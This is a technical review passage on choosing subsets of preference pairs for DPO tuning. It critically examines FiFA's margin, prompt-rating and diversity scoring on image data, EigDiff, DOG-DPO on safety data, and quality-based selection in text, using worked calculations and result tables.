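Information per label can still matter after the developer has paid for the labels. If all the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the most accurate fit uses every pair, as in the linear model. But if computing time limits training to $K$ pairs, only $K$ labels can be used, so it makes sense to choose informative ones. Kveton and colleagues (2025) apply D-optimal design to DPO partly to save computation by selecting from labelled pairs.

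A stronger reason for doubt is that Fisher information describes the weights that fit the labels best, and DPO often stops long before it reaches them. Early in DPO, a pair's value depends on the net push from correct and flipped labels, which levels off as the margin grows but never falls. With a small $\beta$, this can hold for the whole run, so a short run may benefit from margins well above 2.4.

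Results for reward models may not carry over to DPO. Zhao and Jun trained linear reward models, as did Pukdee and colleagues in their tests on real prompts. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ samples, a separate reward model that exploits this can achieve an error of order $k\log d/n$, while the error of DPO is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data to reach the same error, ignoring constants. A subset large enough to train a good reward model could therefore be much too small for DPO.

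## Selecting image pairs by margin and diversity together

FiFA, a filter that Yang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, combines margin and diversity into one score and keeps the image pairs that score highest. They used it to select 5,000 of the roughly 850,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic, then tuned two open image models on those pairs: Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger, newer SDXL. Both models scored higher than versions tuned on the whole collection, and human voters also preferred the SDXL model tuned on the selected pairs. The experiments give fairly good evidence for selecting image pairs by margin, but only slight evidence for adding diversity.

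### How FiFA scores a pair

A pair with prompt $c$ gets the score

$$s = |m_{\text{proxy}}| + \alpha\,q(c) + \gamma\,\log d_k(c).$$

The first term is the absolute proxy margin, which comes from PickScore for the Pick-a-Pic collection. The second term contains $q(c)$, a rating of the prompt from 0 to 10 by the language model GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is told to give higher ratings to well-written, moderately difficult prompts that can teach an image model various concepts, and a 0 to sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts. A detailed prompt about a halfling riding a friendly spider got a 9, the single word "BATMAN" got a 3, and "Selfie of a dead family, crude selfie" got a 0. The third term raises the scores of prompts that are far from their neighbours in the pool. Yang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5, sort the pairs by score and keep the top $K$, with at most five pairs per prompt.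 The resulting 5,000 pairs cover about 2,000 prompts.

The units of the margin determine which term dominates. Yang and colleagues don't state them, but they probably multiplied the raw PickScore margins by 100, as they do when they report results. Raw margins in Pick-a-Pic run from 0 to about 0.1. If they had used these with $\alpha$ at 0.1, one extra rating point would have added as much to the score as the widest margin, and FiFA would have kept almost only top-rated prompts. Instead, the average rating at that setting was 6.55, below the 6.81 of the whole collection.

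On that scale, with both settings at 0.5, raising the rating from 3 to 9 is equivalent to adding 3 units of margin. Doubling the distance to the neighbour is equivalent to adding only 0.35 units, and the distance must grow about sevenfold to match one unit. The diversity term therefore mostly affects the choice between pairs that are already close in margin and rating.

### When the reward model contradicts the label

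FiFA selects pairs by absolute margin but trains on the human labels, so it can keep pairs in which PickScore gives the image the user rejected a much higher score. The published algorithm doesn't check for this. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues list flipped pairs among the kinds of noise that slow training, but an absolute margin can't distinguish a flipped pair from a correct one.

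The subset probably contains few pairs whose labels contradict PickScore's margin. If PickScore's probabilities are right, 0.7% of labels would contradict a margin of 5, or about 33 in 5,000 pairs. If 10% of the labels were coin flips, there would be about 280. PickScore was trained on much the same pairs, so its scores should match their labels more often than they would match the labels of new pairs.

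Dropping the contradicted pairs isn't clearly the right solution, because sometimes the user is right and PickScore is wrong. When that happens, the pair contains information that the reward model lacks. Excluding contradicted pairs, as Deng and colleagues do for text, gives cleaner labels but also makes the subset more dependent on the reward model's scores.

One experiment in the FiFA appendix largely gets round the problem, although Yang and colleagues ran it for another reason. They changed the DPO loss so that each pair counts partly in the labelled order and partly in the reverse order. The share for the reverse order is

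$$\omega = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w)}{0.01}\right).$$

If PickScore contradicts the label by a displayed margin of 3, $\omega$ is 0.95, and the loss in effect relabels the pair. FiFA still raised PickScore faster than selection by margin alone, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on how it handles contradicted pairs. However, this experiment used PickScore for the margins, most of the labelling and the evaluation.

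### Results against the full collection

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second collection, HPDv2, using its own reward model, HPSv2, to compute the margins. The table gives the average scores from both reward models on 446 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with all values multiplied by 100.

| Collection and model | PickScore, untuned | PickScore, full data | PickScore, FiFA | HPSv2, untuned | HPSv2, full data | HPSv2, FiFA |
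|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | 20.82 | 21.19 | 21.64 | 26.26 | 26.37 | 26.95 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.23 | 22.73 | 22.76 | 26.85 | 27.32 | 27.42 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 20.82 | 20.91 | 20.90 | 26.11 | 26.46 | 27.03 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.28 | 22.32 | 22.24 | 26.85 | 26.98 | 27.26 |

For SD1.5 tuned on Pick-a-Pic, FiFA scores 0.45 higher on PickScore than training on the full dataset. If the gap were the same for every prompt, people would prefer the FiFA model's image about 61% of the time. For SDXL the gap is only 0.03, which would make the rate about 51%. That gap is too small to mean much, because the untuned SDXL model's PickScore differs by 0.05 between the two halves of the table (22.23 and 22.28) on the same prompts.

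In the slides, Yang and colleagues offer one reason for the small gain on SDXL. They call the existing collections outdated and want better preferred images from newer models. A filter can only choose among the images already in a collection, and even the preferred ones may not be much better than what a strong model already produces. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferred outputs limits what DPO can achieve on text.

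On SD1.5, FiFA took 6.27 GPU-hours to match the PickScore of a released DPO model, about 72% less than the 22.48 that full-data training took. The reduction on SDXL was much larger, from about 1,760 GPU-hours for the full collection to 18.3 with FiFA, including the time for scoring the pairs. Yang and colleagues extrapolated the 1,760 figure from the first 20 of 1,000 training steps, since they used a publicly released model for this comparison instead of training one themselves. The SD1.5 comparison is fairer because it measures the time needed to reach a given quality. Most of the SDXL reduction comes from running only 100 steps with small batches, and 5,000 random pairs would be just as fast to train on.

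The training settings also differ. For SD1.5, the full-data run used a learning rate of $10^{-8}$ and batches of 2,048 pairs, following the original Diffusion-DPO recipe. The FiFA run used a learning rate ten times higher and batches of 128. A higher learning rate moves the model further at each step, so some of FiFA's faster progress may come from the learning rate rather than the choice of pairs.

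A random subset of the same size avoids this problem. Random pairs did worse than FiFA on SD1.5, so the choice of pairs seems to matter. Yang and colleagues show this as a curve of PickScore over the first few hundred steps. They don't give a table of final scores or repeat the random draw.

### The selecting model as judge

PickScore is used both to select the Pick-a-Pic pairs and to score the tuned models, so the gains need checking with another metric. With PickScore as the selector, FiFA also outperformed full-data training on HPSv2 and on a separate predictor of how attractive an image is, for both models and on all three sets of test prompts.

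When HPSv2 was the selector, FiFA had higher HPSv2 scores than full-data training in all six comparisons, but lower PickScores in all six. Some of the PickScore differences were as small as 0.01, so there may be no real loss, but there is clearly no gain. For SDXL on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the PickScore even fell slightly below that of the untuned model. We would expect this pattern if much of the improvement were a better fit to the particular preferences HPSv2 encodes. The attractiveness predictor did give FiFA higher scores in all six cases, but it ignores the prompt, so an image can score well without showing what the user asked for.

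Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third reward model, ImageReward, and the score again rose faster with FiFA than with random pairs or the full data. They conclude that the method doesn't rely on a particular reward model. The experiment shows that several reward models can serve as selectors, but it doesn't address the circularity, because they used ImageReward both to compute the margins and to evaluate the results.

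The human vote is much better evidence. For each of 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, three people compared images from the FiFA version of SDXL and the full-data version, shown side by side in random order. The table gives the percentage of votes.

| Question | FiFA | Full data | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 54.8 | 37.0 | 8.2 |
| Look of the image | 54.3 | 37.2 | 8.5 |
| Match to the prompt | 46.3 | 31.2 | 22.5 |

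The overall lead is 17.8 percentage points. Even if the three people who judged each prompt always agreed, leaving only 400 independent votes, the sampling error would be less than 5 points. The lead is also larger than the reward model, PickScore, would predict. On the benchmark's prompts, FiFA's PickScore was only 0.07 higher, which corresponds to a preference of about 52%, but people who didn't declare a tie preferred its images 60% of the time. A gain that came only from PickScore's quirks would show a large difference in score and a small one in votes.

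However, the voters compared FiFA only with the released full-data model, which someone else had trained with different settings. They didn't see images from a model tuned on random pairs or on pairs selected by margin alone. The vote is therefore strong evidence that tuning on a small subset can produce a better model than the released one, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from margins, diversity, prompt ratings or training settings.

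### What each criterion contributes

Yang and colleagues tuned SD1.5 on subsets chosen by one criterion at a time and tracked PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The full method, which combines margin, prompt ratings and diversity, did best, but selecting the largest margins alone did nearly as well. Selecting the smallest margins did worst. Chen and colleagues also found that large margins did better than small ones in their margin test. Selecting by prompt ratings alone or diversity alone had little effect.

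These results probably exaggerate the importance of the margin, since PickScore again both selects the pairs and scores the results. They may also understate the value of diversity. The test prompts come from the same users as the training prompts, so a model that has learned only the popular subjects can still get a good average. Yang and colleagues show a few pictures of raccoons in different artistic styles, and the model tuned with the diversity term handles "Vincent van Gogh" and "abstract cubism" better than the one tuned without it. An average could plausibly hide this benefit, but a few pictures are weak evidence for it.

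Another baseline selected the pairs whose chosen images had the highest PickScores, and it did worse than FiFA. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that good chosen outputs matter more than large margins, because they compared outputs for the same prompt, while this baseline ranked pairs by raw reward across prompts.

Selecting by margin narrows the range of prompts. The entropy of their words fell from 8.05 in the full collection to 7.18 in a subset with the largest margins. If these figures use natural logarithms, that is equivalent to a drop from about 3,100 equally common words to about 1,300. Adding the diversity term with $\gamma$ at 0.5 raised the entropy to 7.46, or about 1,700 words. Another measure, based on the singular values of the prompt embeddings, fell from 7.47 to 7.03 and rose to 7.30 with the diversity term. However, any small subset misses many of the rare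 words in a large collection, so random selection would also have reduced the word entropy. Without a random subset for comparison, it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the margin filter.

Diversity matters more when the pool is repetitive. In a pilot experiment, Yang and colleagues built a pool from prompts that shared keywords or appeared more than 20 times in Pick-a-Pic. FiFA's PickScore was about as good as with the full set, but dropped when they removed the diversity term, because FiFA then trained mostly on similar prompts. This is the paper's clearest evidence for diversity, but the pool was built to make diversity useful. In the ordinary collection, the cap of five pairs per prompt may already remove much of the repetition.

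The margin filter also selects worse prompts. The average prompt rating was 6.81 in the full collection but 5.71 among the pairs with the largest margins. Adding the rating term, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, raised it to 7.84. This term also seems important for safety. Yang and colleagues generated 200 images for each of three neutral prompts about women, such as "a woman standing", and labelled the harmful ones themselves. The model tuned on the full collection produced many more sexual or otherwise harmful images than the untuned model, while the model tuned on the FiFA subset produced fewer. The prompt ratings are the most likely reason, since neither a large margin nor an unusual prompt makes an image safe. A developer who copied only FiFA's margin and diversity terms could lose this benefit.

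### How many pairs, and how large a margin?

The PickScore rose as the subset grew from 500 to 5,000 pairs, then fell with subsets of 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000. Yang and colleagues explain that a very small subset leads to overfitting on too few prompts, while a larger one includes pairs with small margins or bad prompts. The number of training steps may also partly explain the decline. In 1,000 steps with batches of 128, the model trains on each of 5,000 pairs about 26 times, but on each of 50,000 pairs only two or three times. If all the runs had the same number of steps, adding weaker pairs would have reduced the training on the clearest ones. With longer runs, the best subset size might then have been larger.

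Yang and colleagues compared subset sizes and values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ on the same test prompts that they used for the final evaluation, which also gives their chosen settings, including the 5,000 pairs, a slight advantage in the main results. The effect is probably small for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, since performance stayed high over a wide range of values and the same values also worked on HPDv2.

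In another test, they removed the 10% of pairs with the largest margins from the pool and ran FiFA on the rest. The PickScore was clearly lower. FiFA normally keeps fewer than 1% of the pairs, so this removed nearly all of its usual choices and left pairs that were only moderately clear. The widest margins were therefore useful on these images, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that they hurt on text. This may be because the pairs came from different sources. Xiao and colleagues paired the best and worst of hundreds of answers, while Pick-a-Pic users compared two images at a time, so a wide margin in Pick-a-Pic is less likely to involve an extremely bad output. The result also fits the idea that a short DPO run benefits from clearer labels than those at the most informative margin, 2.4.

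Yang and colleagues also found that the training loss fell quickly on the FiFA subset but hardly settled on the full collection, and they describe training on the subset as more stable. These loss curves add little to the case for FiFA, because clear, mostly consistent pairs are easier to fit than a collection full of near-ties, whatever the quality of the resulting model.

### Later work on coverage

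Developers of large image models also pay attention to the mix of their data, and they sometimes limit one kind of variety on purpose. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes sorting training images into 16 categories, such as portraits, food and charts, to help balance the collection. The team kept artistic images to about 0.5% of the data in the first stage of training, because a larger share made photographs less realistic, and raised the share to 2.5% later. The team observed this effect during development, not in a controlled test, and it concerns general training images instead of preference pairs.

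Jarca, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *EigDiff*, ran a controlled test of coverage on preference pairs. Their method doesn't use a reward model. It turns every image into a vector with an image encoder and applies principal component analysis to the chosen images, which finds the directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ in which they vary most. Each pair then gets a score for each direction,

$$S_i = w_i^\top (x_w - x_l),$$

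where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected images. This is the part of the pair's difference vector that lies along $w_i$, so unlike FiFA's prompt distance, the method directly measures the kind of diversity that matters in the linear model.

EigDiff selects pairs in two stages. It first takes the highest-scoring pairs for the strongest directions, which together account for up to 60% of the variance. It then turns to the next directions, which bring the total to as much as 80%, divides their scores into four ranges and draws pairs at random from each. These thresholds are the ones used for Pick-a-Pic. The first stage supplies 1,024 pairs and the second six times as many, for a total of 7,168 from a sample of 100,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs.

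The first stage has a flaw, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The analysis could return $-w_i$ instead of $w_i$, and EigDiff would then select the pairs at the opposite end of the scale. Suppose one direction runs from cool colours to warm ones and people have no overall preference between them. Among pairs with a clear colour difference, the warmer image won in about half and the cooler one in the rest. EigDiff keeps only one of these groups, so the model learns a preference that people don't have. Selecting the pairs with the largest absolute scores would give difference vectors that are just as long, without this bias.

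Jarca and colleagues ran DPO on SD1.5 and another image model, PixArt-α, using three collections. They compared EigDiff with random selection and four established subset-selection methods, including k-center-greedy. The table gives PickScores averaged over three runs.

| Training pairs | SD1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SD1.5, Rapidata | PixArt-α, Pick-a-Pic | PixArt-α, HPDv2 | PixArt-α, Rapidata |
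|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 20.536 | 20.779 | 20.373 | 21.979 | 22.517 | 21.553 |
| Random | 20.669 | 20.977 | 20.432 | 21.983 | 22.442 | 21.545 |
| K-center | 20.645 | 20.571 | 20.394 | 21.982 | 22.395 | 21.550 |
| EigDiff | 20.705 | 20.994 | 20.459 | 21.989 | 22.463 | 21.561 |
| Full data | 21.107 | 21.019 | 20.435 | 21.990 | 22.429 | 21.554 |

EigDiff beat random selection in all six cases, but by at most 0.036 in PickScore. Even the largest lead corresponds to a preference of less than 51%, and many of the leads are no larger than the variation between runs. The PixArt-α results are particularly hard to use, because tuning hardly changed that model's score on two collections and lowered it on the third. The second, more varied stage of the selection also added almost nothing. On Pick-a-Pic with SD1.5, the first stage alone scored 20.703, compared with 20.705 for both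 stages.

With SD1.5 on HPDv2, k-center, which selects for diversity, scored 0.41 below random selection and 0.21 below the untuned model. A likely reason is that it tends to select outliers. On the other two collections, k-center with SD1.5 was only slightly worse than random selection.

Full-data training had one large lead, of 0.40 with SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. But Jarca and colleagues gave every run the same number of passes over its data, so the full-data model trained for 50,000 steps and the EigDiff model for only 3,584. When they also trained on the EigDiff subset for 50,000 steps, the resulting model overtook the full-data model late in the run, while a model trained on a random subset stayed behind for almost the whole run. This suggests that the EigDiff model had trailed more because it trained for too few steps than because its subset lacked information. The comparison uses only one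 full-data run, though it was the best of the three.

The PickScore also rose steadily, from 20.627 to 20.864, when the first stage was enlarged from 512 pairs to 4,096 and the second stage in proportion. Yang and colleagues found a decline beyond 5,000 pairs. Jarca and colleagues didn't, but they increased the number of training steps with the data. EigDiff also doesn't rank pairs by margin, so enlarging the subset doesn't necessarily add less clear pairs. Jarca and colleagues didn't test a margin filter or FiFA, so their results can't show whether covering more directions would improve a subset already chosen for its large margins.

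## Selecting text pairs by signal strength and diversity together

DOG-DPO, a selection method for text published in June 2026, follows the linear model more closely than FiFA does. It computes diversity from difference vectors instead of prompts, and it compares each candidate with the pairs already selected. It doesn't use a reward model, so it measures strength by the length of a feature vector instead of the reward margin. Zhang and colleagues tested it on safety data, where training on the 12% of pairs it selected gave much better results than training on a random subset of the same size. They compared it with full-data training on two models, and it did better on only one.

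### From difference vectors to a kernel

The method first passes every pair through a frozen copy of the model that is about to be tuned. For each token, the model computes a long vector called a hidden state. Averaging the last layer's hidden states over an output gives a single vector $h$, and the pair's difference vector is

$$z = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l).$$

The pool combines five safety collections, which range from 5,721 to 130,575 pairs. Principal component analysis of the largest collection finds the 50 directions in which its difference vectors vary most, and these form a shared basis. The method analyses each of the other collections in the same way, removes what the shared basis covers, and uses the remainder as a basis specific to that collection. This is meant to keep unusual risks in a small collection from being overlooked among the common ones.

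Next, the method measures how far each difference vector extends along every direction and squares the results to get the pair's features, $\phi$. To avoid selecting outliers, it multiplies the collection-specific features by a weight that shrinks as a pair becomes less typical of its collection. This weight can be tiny even for ordinary pairs. With ten normally distributed directions, the squared distance from the centre averages ten, which gives a weight of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight pushes these features towards zero for most pairs, so it is unclear how much the collection-specific bases contribute.

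Squaring also discards the signs of the entries, which matter for coverage. The difference vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) together give a design matrix with two equal eigenvalues, so they cover both directions equally. But their squared features are both (1, 1), so DOG-DPO treats them as duplicates.

The strength of pair $i$ is the length of its feature vector, $q_i = \|\phi_i\|$. A matrix called a kernel combines strength with similarity:

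$$L_{ij} = q_i\,q_j\,K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi_i-\phi_j\|^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The similarity $K_{ij}$ is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $s$. The method builds the subset one pair at a time. At each step it adds the pair with the highest value of

$$\theta\,q_i + (1-\theta)\,\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which pair $i$ would increase the logarithm of the kernel's determinant. The main experiments set $\theta$ to 0.1.

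The strength term, which Zhang and colleagues call "quality", doesn't measure whether either output is good or how much better the chosen one is. As in the linear model, a long difference vector can have a margin of zero. For example, two equally good answers in different languages would probably have very different hidden states but almost the same reward. Because the vector's length is squared, doubling it quadruples the strength, which favours extreme pairs more than unsquared length would.

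The directions partly reflect the subject of the prompt. The pairs with the largest values on the main shared directions are mostly refusals of harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues label the directions by the kind of request, such as fraud, violent crime or manipulation. Prompt features cancel in a linear reward model, but a language model's hidden states for an output also depend on the prompt. The diversity term may therefore be selecting pairs that differ in subject as well as in what the model can learn from them.

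### Spreading out, then filling in

Zhang and colleagues divide selection into two phases. Early on, the method chooses pairs unlike those already selected, which raises a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Once the subset covers the main directions, they argue, more diversity adds little, and the method turns to strong pairs. They base the later phase on an upper bound. For a subset of $n$ pairs, the kernel's determinant can't exceed the $n$th power of the average $q_i^2$, so only stronger pairs can raise that bound.

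One can check this account by writing out the gain. Leaving aside a tiny constant that the method adds for numerical stability, a candidate's gain when the subset holds a single pair is

$$\Delta_i = \log q_i^2 + \log(1-K^2),$$

where $K$ is its similarity to that pair. Suppose the subset contains a pair of strength 3. One candidate has a strength of 2.9 and a similarity of 0.99, and another has a strength of 1.5 and a similarity of 0.1. Their gains are −1.8 and 0.8, so the method picks the weaker but more distinct pair.

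The penalty is severe only for near-copies. A similarity of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.29, which a candidate can offset by being 15% stronger, whereas a similarity of 0.99 requires a candidate about seven times as strong. The width $s$ therefore strongly affects the result. If it is very small, almost all pairs count as different from one another, the penalty disappears, and the method selects the strongest pairs.

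With more pairs in the subset, the penalty depends on how well they jointly account for the candidate. It starts at zero, so the first choice is always the strongest pair, and it can only increase as the subset grows. Strength determines later choices if the remaining candidates are about equally redundant, but neither bound guarantees this. The measurements don't clearly show such a switch either. Zhang and colleagues report that the method kept selecting complementary pairs throughout the ranking, while selection by strength alone became redundant much sooner. This is good evidence that the diversity term works as intended, but not much evidence about the order of the phases.

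### Results on safety data

Zhang and colleagues selected 10,000 or 30,000 pairs from the pool of about 259,000 and used them to run DPO on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B. Their robustness score is how often attempts to obtain harmful answers fail, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Llama, 10,000 | Llama, 30,000 | Gemma, 10,000 | Gemma, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
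| Random | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.679 | 0.692 |
| K-means clusters | 0.907 | 0.898 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Strength only | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| Strength and diversity | 0.956 | 0.966 | 0.765 | 0.773 |

The untuned models scored 0.746 (Llama) and 0.616 (Gemma), and training on the full pool raised these to 0.977 and 0.744. On Llama, the 30,000 selected pairs therefore gave nearly all of the improvement that the full pool did. The gap was larger on utility, the average of a truthfulness test and a toxicity test, where training on the selected pairs gave 0.576 and training on the full pool gave 0.603.

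On Gemma, DOG-DPO's selected pairs beat the full data on both utility and robustness. But so did 30,000 pairs chosen by k-means, which also had higher utility than DOG-DPO's (0.487 against 0.471). Another baseline, Laser, reached a robustness of 0.765. Since several quite different subsets beat the full data, the way the full run was trained is probably part of the reason. Judging by the running times, it made the same three passes over its data as the other runs, and so took almost nine times as many steps, which may have been too many for such a small model.

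The lead over random selection, 15 points on Llama and 8 on Gemma, is much too large to be sampling error. However, it is odd that tripling the random subset on Llama raised robustness by only 0.002, even though the full pool reached 0.977. All the runs used the same random seed, and a few more random draws would have shown whether this one was unlucky.

A model can also resist harmful requests by refusing too much. To check, Zhang and colleagues used 250 harmless prompts that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. Llama refused 15.7% of them after training on the selected pairs, 16.0% after random selection and 16.3% after full-data training. Gemma also refused slightly fewer after training on the selected pairs than after either alternative. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the gain in robustness doesn't seem to have made the models worse in other ways.

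They also tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Averaged over four benchmarks, harmful attempts succeeded 2.2% of the time with DOG-DPO's 30,000 pairs and 5.3% with randomly chosen pairs. They did not tune this model on the full dataset.

Selecting pairs and training on them took just under two hours on Llama, compared with about 13 hours for the full pool. Most of the selection time goes on computing hidden states. However, the test favours the method. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two outputs in a safety pair usually differ sharply, because one refuses and the other complies. Hidden states probably capture that contrast better than they capture a slight difference in how clearly two outputs explain something.

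### How much strength is enough?

In the table, the diversity term seems to matter most when the budget is small. At 10,000 pairs, it adds almost five points to robustness on Llama and almost four on Gemma. At 30,000, it adds half a point or less, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, since each repeated pair takes up a larger share of a small subset.

Another experiment varied $\theta$ with 30,000 pairs. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 left the results on one benchmark unchanged and cut successful attacks on another by 22% or 50%, depending on how the answers were judged. Larger values made every measure worse. At $\theta = 1$, where the method takes the strongest pairs, attacks succeeded more than twice as often as at $\theta = 0$ on one benchmark and about seven times as often on another.

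Zhang and colleagues call $\theta = 0$ the pure-diversity setting, but the kernel still contains each pair's strength, so the experiment shows that a little extra strength helps without testing diversity alone. The effect of a weight of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the two terms. The largest projections in the paper's examples are above 100, so their squares are above 10,000, while the diversity gain is a logarithm. Without rescaling, strength would determine nearly every selection even at a weight of 0.1. The paper describes its features as bounded, but its formulas don't include a rescaling step.

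Taking the strongest pairs did badly in this experiment, although the strength-only subset in the table, which was chosen by a different rule, did well with the same budget. That rule gives each pair one score for the shared directions and another for the specific ones, rescales both within each collection, and favours pairs that no other pair beats on both. The rescaling gives every collection a chance to contribute, whereas a single ranking can take most of its pairs from whichever collection has the longest vectors. Much of the benefit attributed to diversity may therefore come from balancing the collections, which a developer could also do with a quota.

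The paper explains this differently, describing the strongest pairs as easy, large-margin examples that produce small gradients. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure reward margins, and DPO gives every pair the same gradient weight at the start of training. Their only baseline that used a reward model, a form of rejection sampling, almost matched DOG-DPO on Llama with 30,000 pairs (0.960) but was not far above random selection on Gemma (0.717). The experiments don't include a margin-based filter such as BeeS, so it is still unknown whether an actual reward margin would work better than vector length in the same kernel.

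### Is output quality the missing criterion?

Neither signal strength nor diversity ensures that the chosen outputs are good. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, argue that selection by margin overlooks the quality of the outputs. A pair of excellent answers can have the same small margin as a pair of terrible ones, but the excellent pair gives the model something better to imitate.

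They score every output for a prompt and call the mean of the scores quality and the variance variability. With two outputs, the variance is a quarter of the squared margin, so ranking by variability is the same as ranking by absolute margin. In the main experiments, an output's score is its similarity to an answer written by GPT-4o. They put the most variable third of the prompts in one group and divide the rest into high and low quality.

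The table gives AlpacaEval win rates (%) for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The DPO figures are averages over three runs. The paper's text attributes them to SimPO, but they match the paper's other DPO results.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.2 | 4.9 |
| High variability | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Low variability, low quality | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Low variability, high quality | 16.8 | 25.2 |
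| Full data | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Under DPO, pairs with wide margins did worse than randomly selected pairs, and the high-quality third came close to the full data. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues drew pairs at random, without regard to quality, from the low-variability region, where margins are small. The win rate was 13.7%, about the same as for a random third of the full data in a matching run (13.5%). Keeping only the higher-quality half of that region raised the win rate by four points, to 17.7%.

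The SimPO results show much larger differences but are harder to trust. Selecting for low variability alone gave 6.3%, selecting for quality alone gave 4.8%, and combining the two gave 25.2%. If quality and variability were unrelated, the quality-only and combined subsets would share two thirds of their prompts, and replacing the other third is an implausible explanation for a 20-point gain. The untuned model scored 4.0%, so by this measure most of these runs had barely changed it, and training may have progressed furthest on the combined subset. A higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

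Even the DPO gain appears on only one benchmark. On the other two, the high-quality third scored about the same as the random third over the same three runs (47.8% against 47.1%, and 40.9% against 41.2%), while the high-variability third did worse on both. The AlpacaEval figures also don't appear to be corrected for length, and answers that resemble GPT-4o's may well be longer than average. For Mistral-7B under DPO, all four subsets had AlpacaEval win rates between 6.7% and 7.2%, and the high-quality subset had the lowest.

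The poor results for wide margins conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found large proxy margins better than random pairs on UltraFeedback. Variability has no sign, so it can select pairs in which the score contradicts the label. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for only the name of the person who sings a particular song in a film. The collection's annotator rated the correct reply, "LaVern Baker", below a reply that named Cher. The correct reply had a similarity score of 1.0 and the others scored 0.22 or less, so the variability is high and the label is wrong. Lee and colleagues found such disagreements mostly in the high-variability and low-quality groups. Wrong labels can't fully explain the poor results, because the models already ranked most high-variability pairs in the labelled order at the start of SimPO training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models had little left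 to learn from these pairs.

The map is designed for choosing which prompts to send to annotators. A human label costs an estimated $0.67, compared with about half a cent for a reference answer. Selecting pairs with small margins is easier to justify before labeling than in a finished dataset, although the experiments used existing labels.

Together with Pan and colleagues' findings on chosen outputs, this is decent evidence that filtering by margin should also account for quality, but weaker evidence for selecting by quality alone. Under SimPO, selecting by quality alone beat random selection on two benchmarks but not on AlpacaEval, and it did worse than the combined rule on all three. In the FiFA experiments, tuning on the image pairs with the highest-scoring chosen images did worse than tuning on FiFA's selection. Selecting by average score also requires scores that are comparable across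 prompts, which Bradley–Terry rewards are not, and it may favour easy prompts that every model answers well.

Quality can't replace diversity either, because a set of excellent answers to near-identical prompts is still repetitive. Lee and colleagues didn't test a diversity criterion, but Zhang and colleagues compared DOG-DPO with DEITA, in which a language model rates each example for quality and complexity. With 30,000 pairs, DEITA's robustness was close to random selection's on Llama (0.829 against 0.811) and Gemma (0.677 against 0.692). The reward-model baseline did well only on Llama. These results favour diversity on safety data, but no run added a quality term to DOG-DPO, so they don't show whether the two criteria work better together.

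*Data-DPO* tests that combination, but it is only an analogy for preference pairs because, despite its name, it selects instruction examples for models that handle images and text. It gives each example a learned preference score, which predicts how much one training step would reduce the model's loss on that example. The researchers tried different combinations of this score with a quality rating and a diversity term, keeping 10% of the data. The figures give performance relative to full-data training, which is 100.

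| Selection rule | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| Random | 95.3 |
| Preference score | 92.3 |
| Preference score and quality | 93.3 |
| Preference score and diversity | 99.3 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.2 |
| All three | 102.6 |

The preference score alone did worse than random selection, probably because it selected a narrow range of easy examples. Adding diversity corrected most of this problem. Adding quality corrected very little of it, though quality did help once diversity was included. Using another model to rate quality lowered the combined result from 102.6 to 100.5, so small differences in the table may not mean much. If a margin filter narrows preference data in a similar way, a quality term would not fix the problem. But these examples have no rejected outputs, and the preference score is not a reward margin.

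### Several rejected outputs for one prompt

Quality and diversity compete less when a prompt has one chosen output and several rejected ones, because a developer can keep the best available answer as the chosen output and vary only the rejected ones. *MASS-DPO* (2026) uses D-optimal design to choose the rejected outputs.

Such a design can select different pairs than choosing the widest margins would. Suppose the reward is the sum of an accuracy score and a politeness score, and the chosen answer scores 3 on both. Three other answers score (0, 3), (0.5, 3) and (3, 1), which gives difference vectors of (3, 0), (2.5, 0) and (0, 2) and margins of 3, 2.5 and 2. The two widest margins both come from inaccurate answers, and the determinant of their design matrix is zero. Replacing the second inaccurate answer with the rude one raises the determinant to 36 and lowers the total margin by only 0.5.

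The determinant also grows with the length of the difference vectors, so this kind of design may favour bizarre outputs, like the extreme rejected answers that did harm in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Limiting how unusual a rejected answer can be would reduce this risk.

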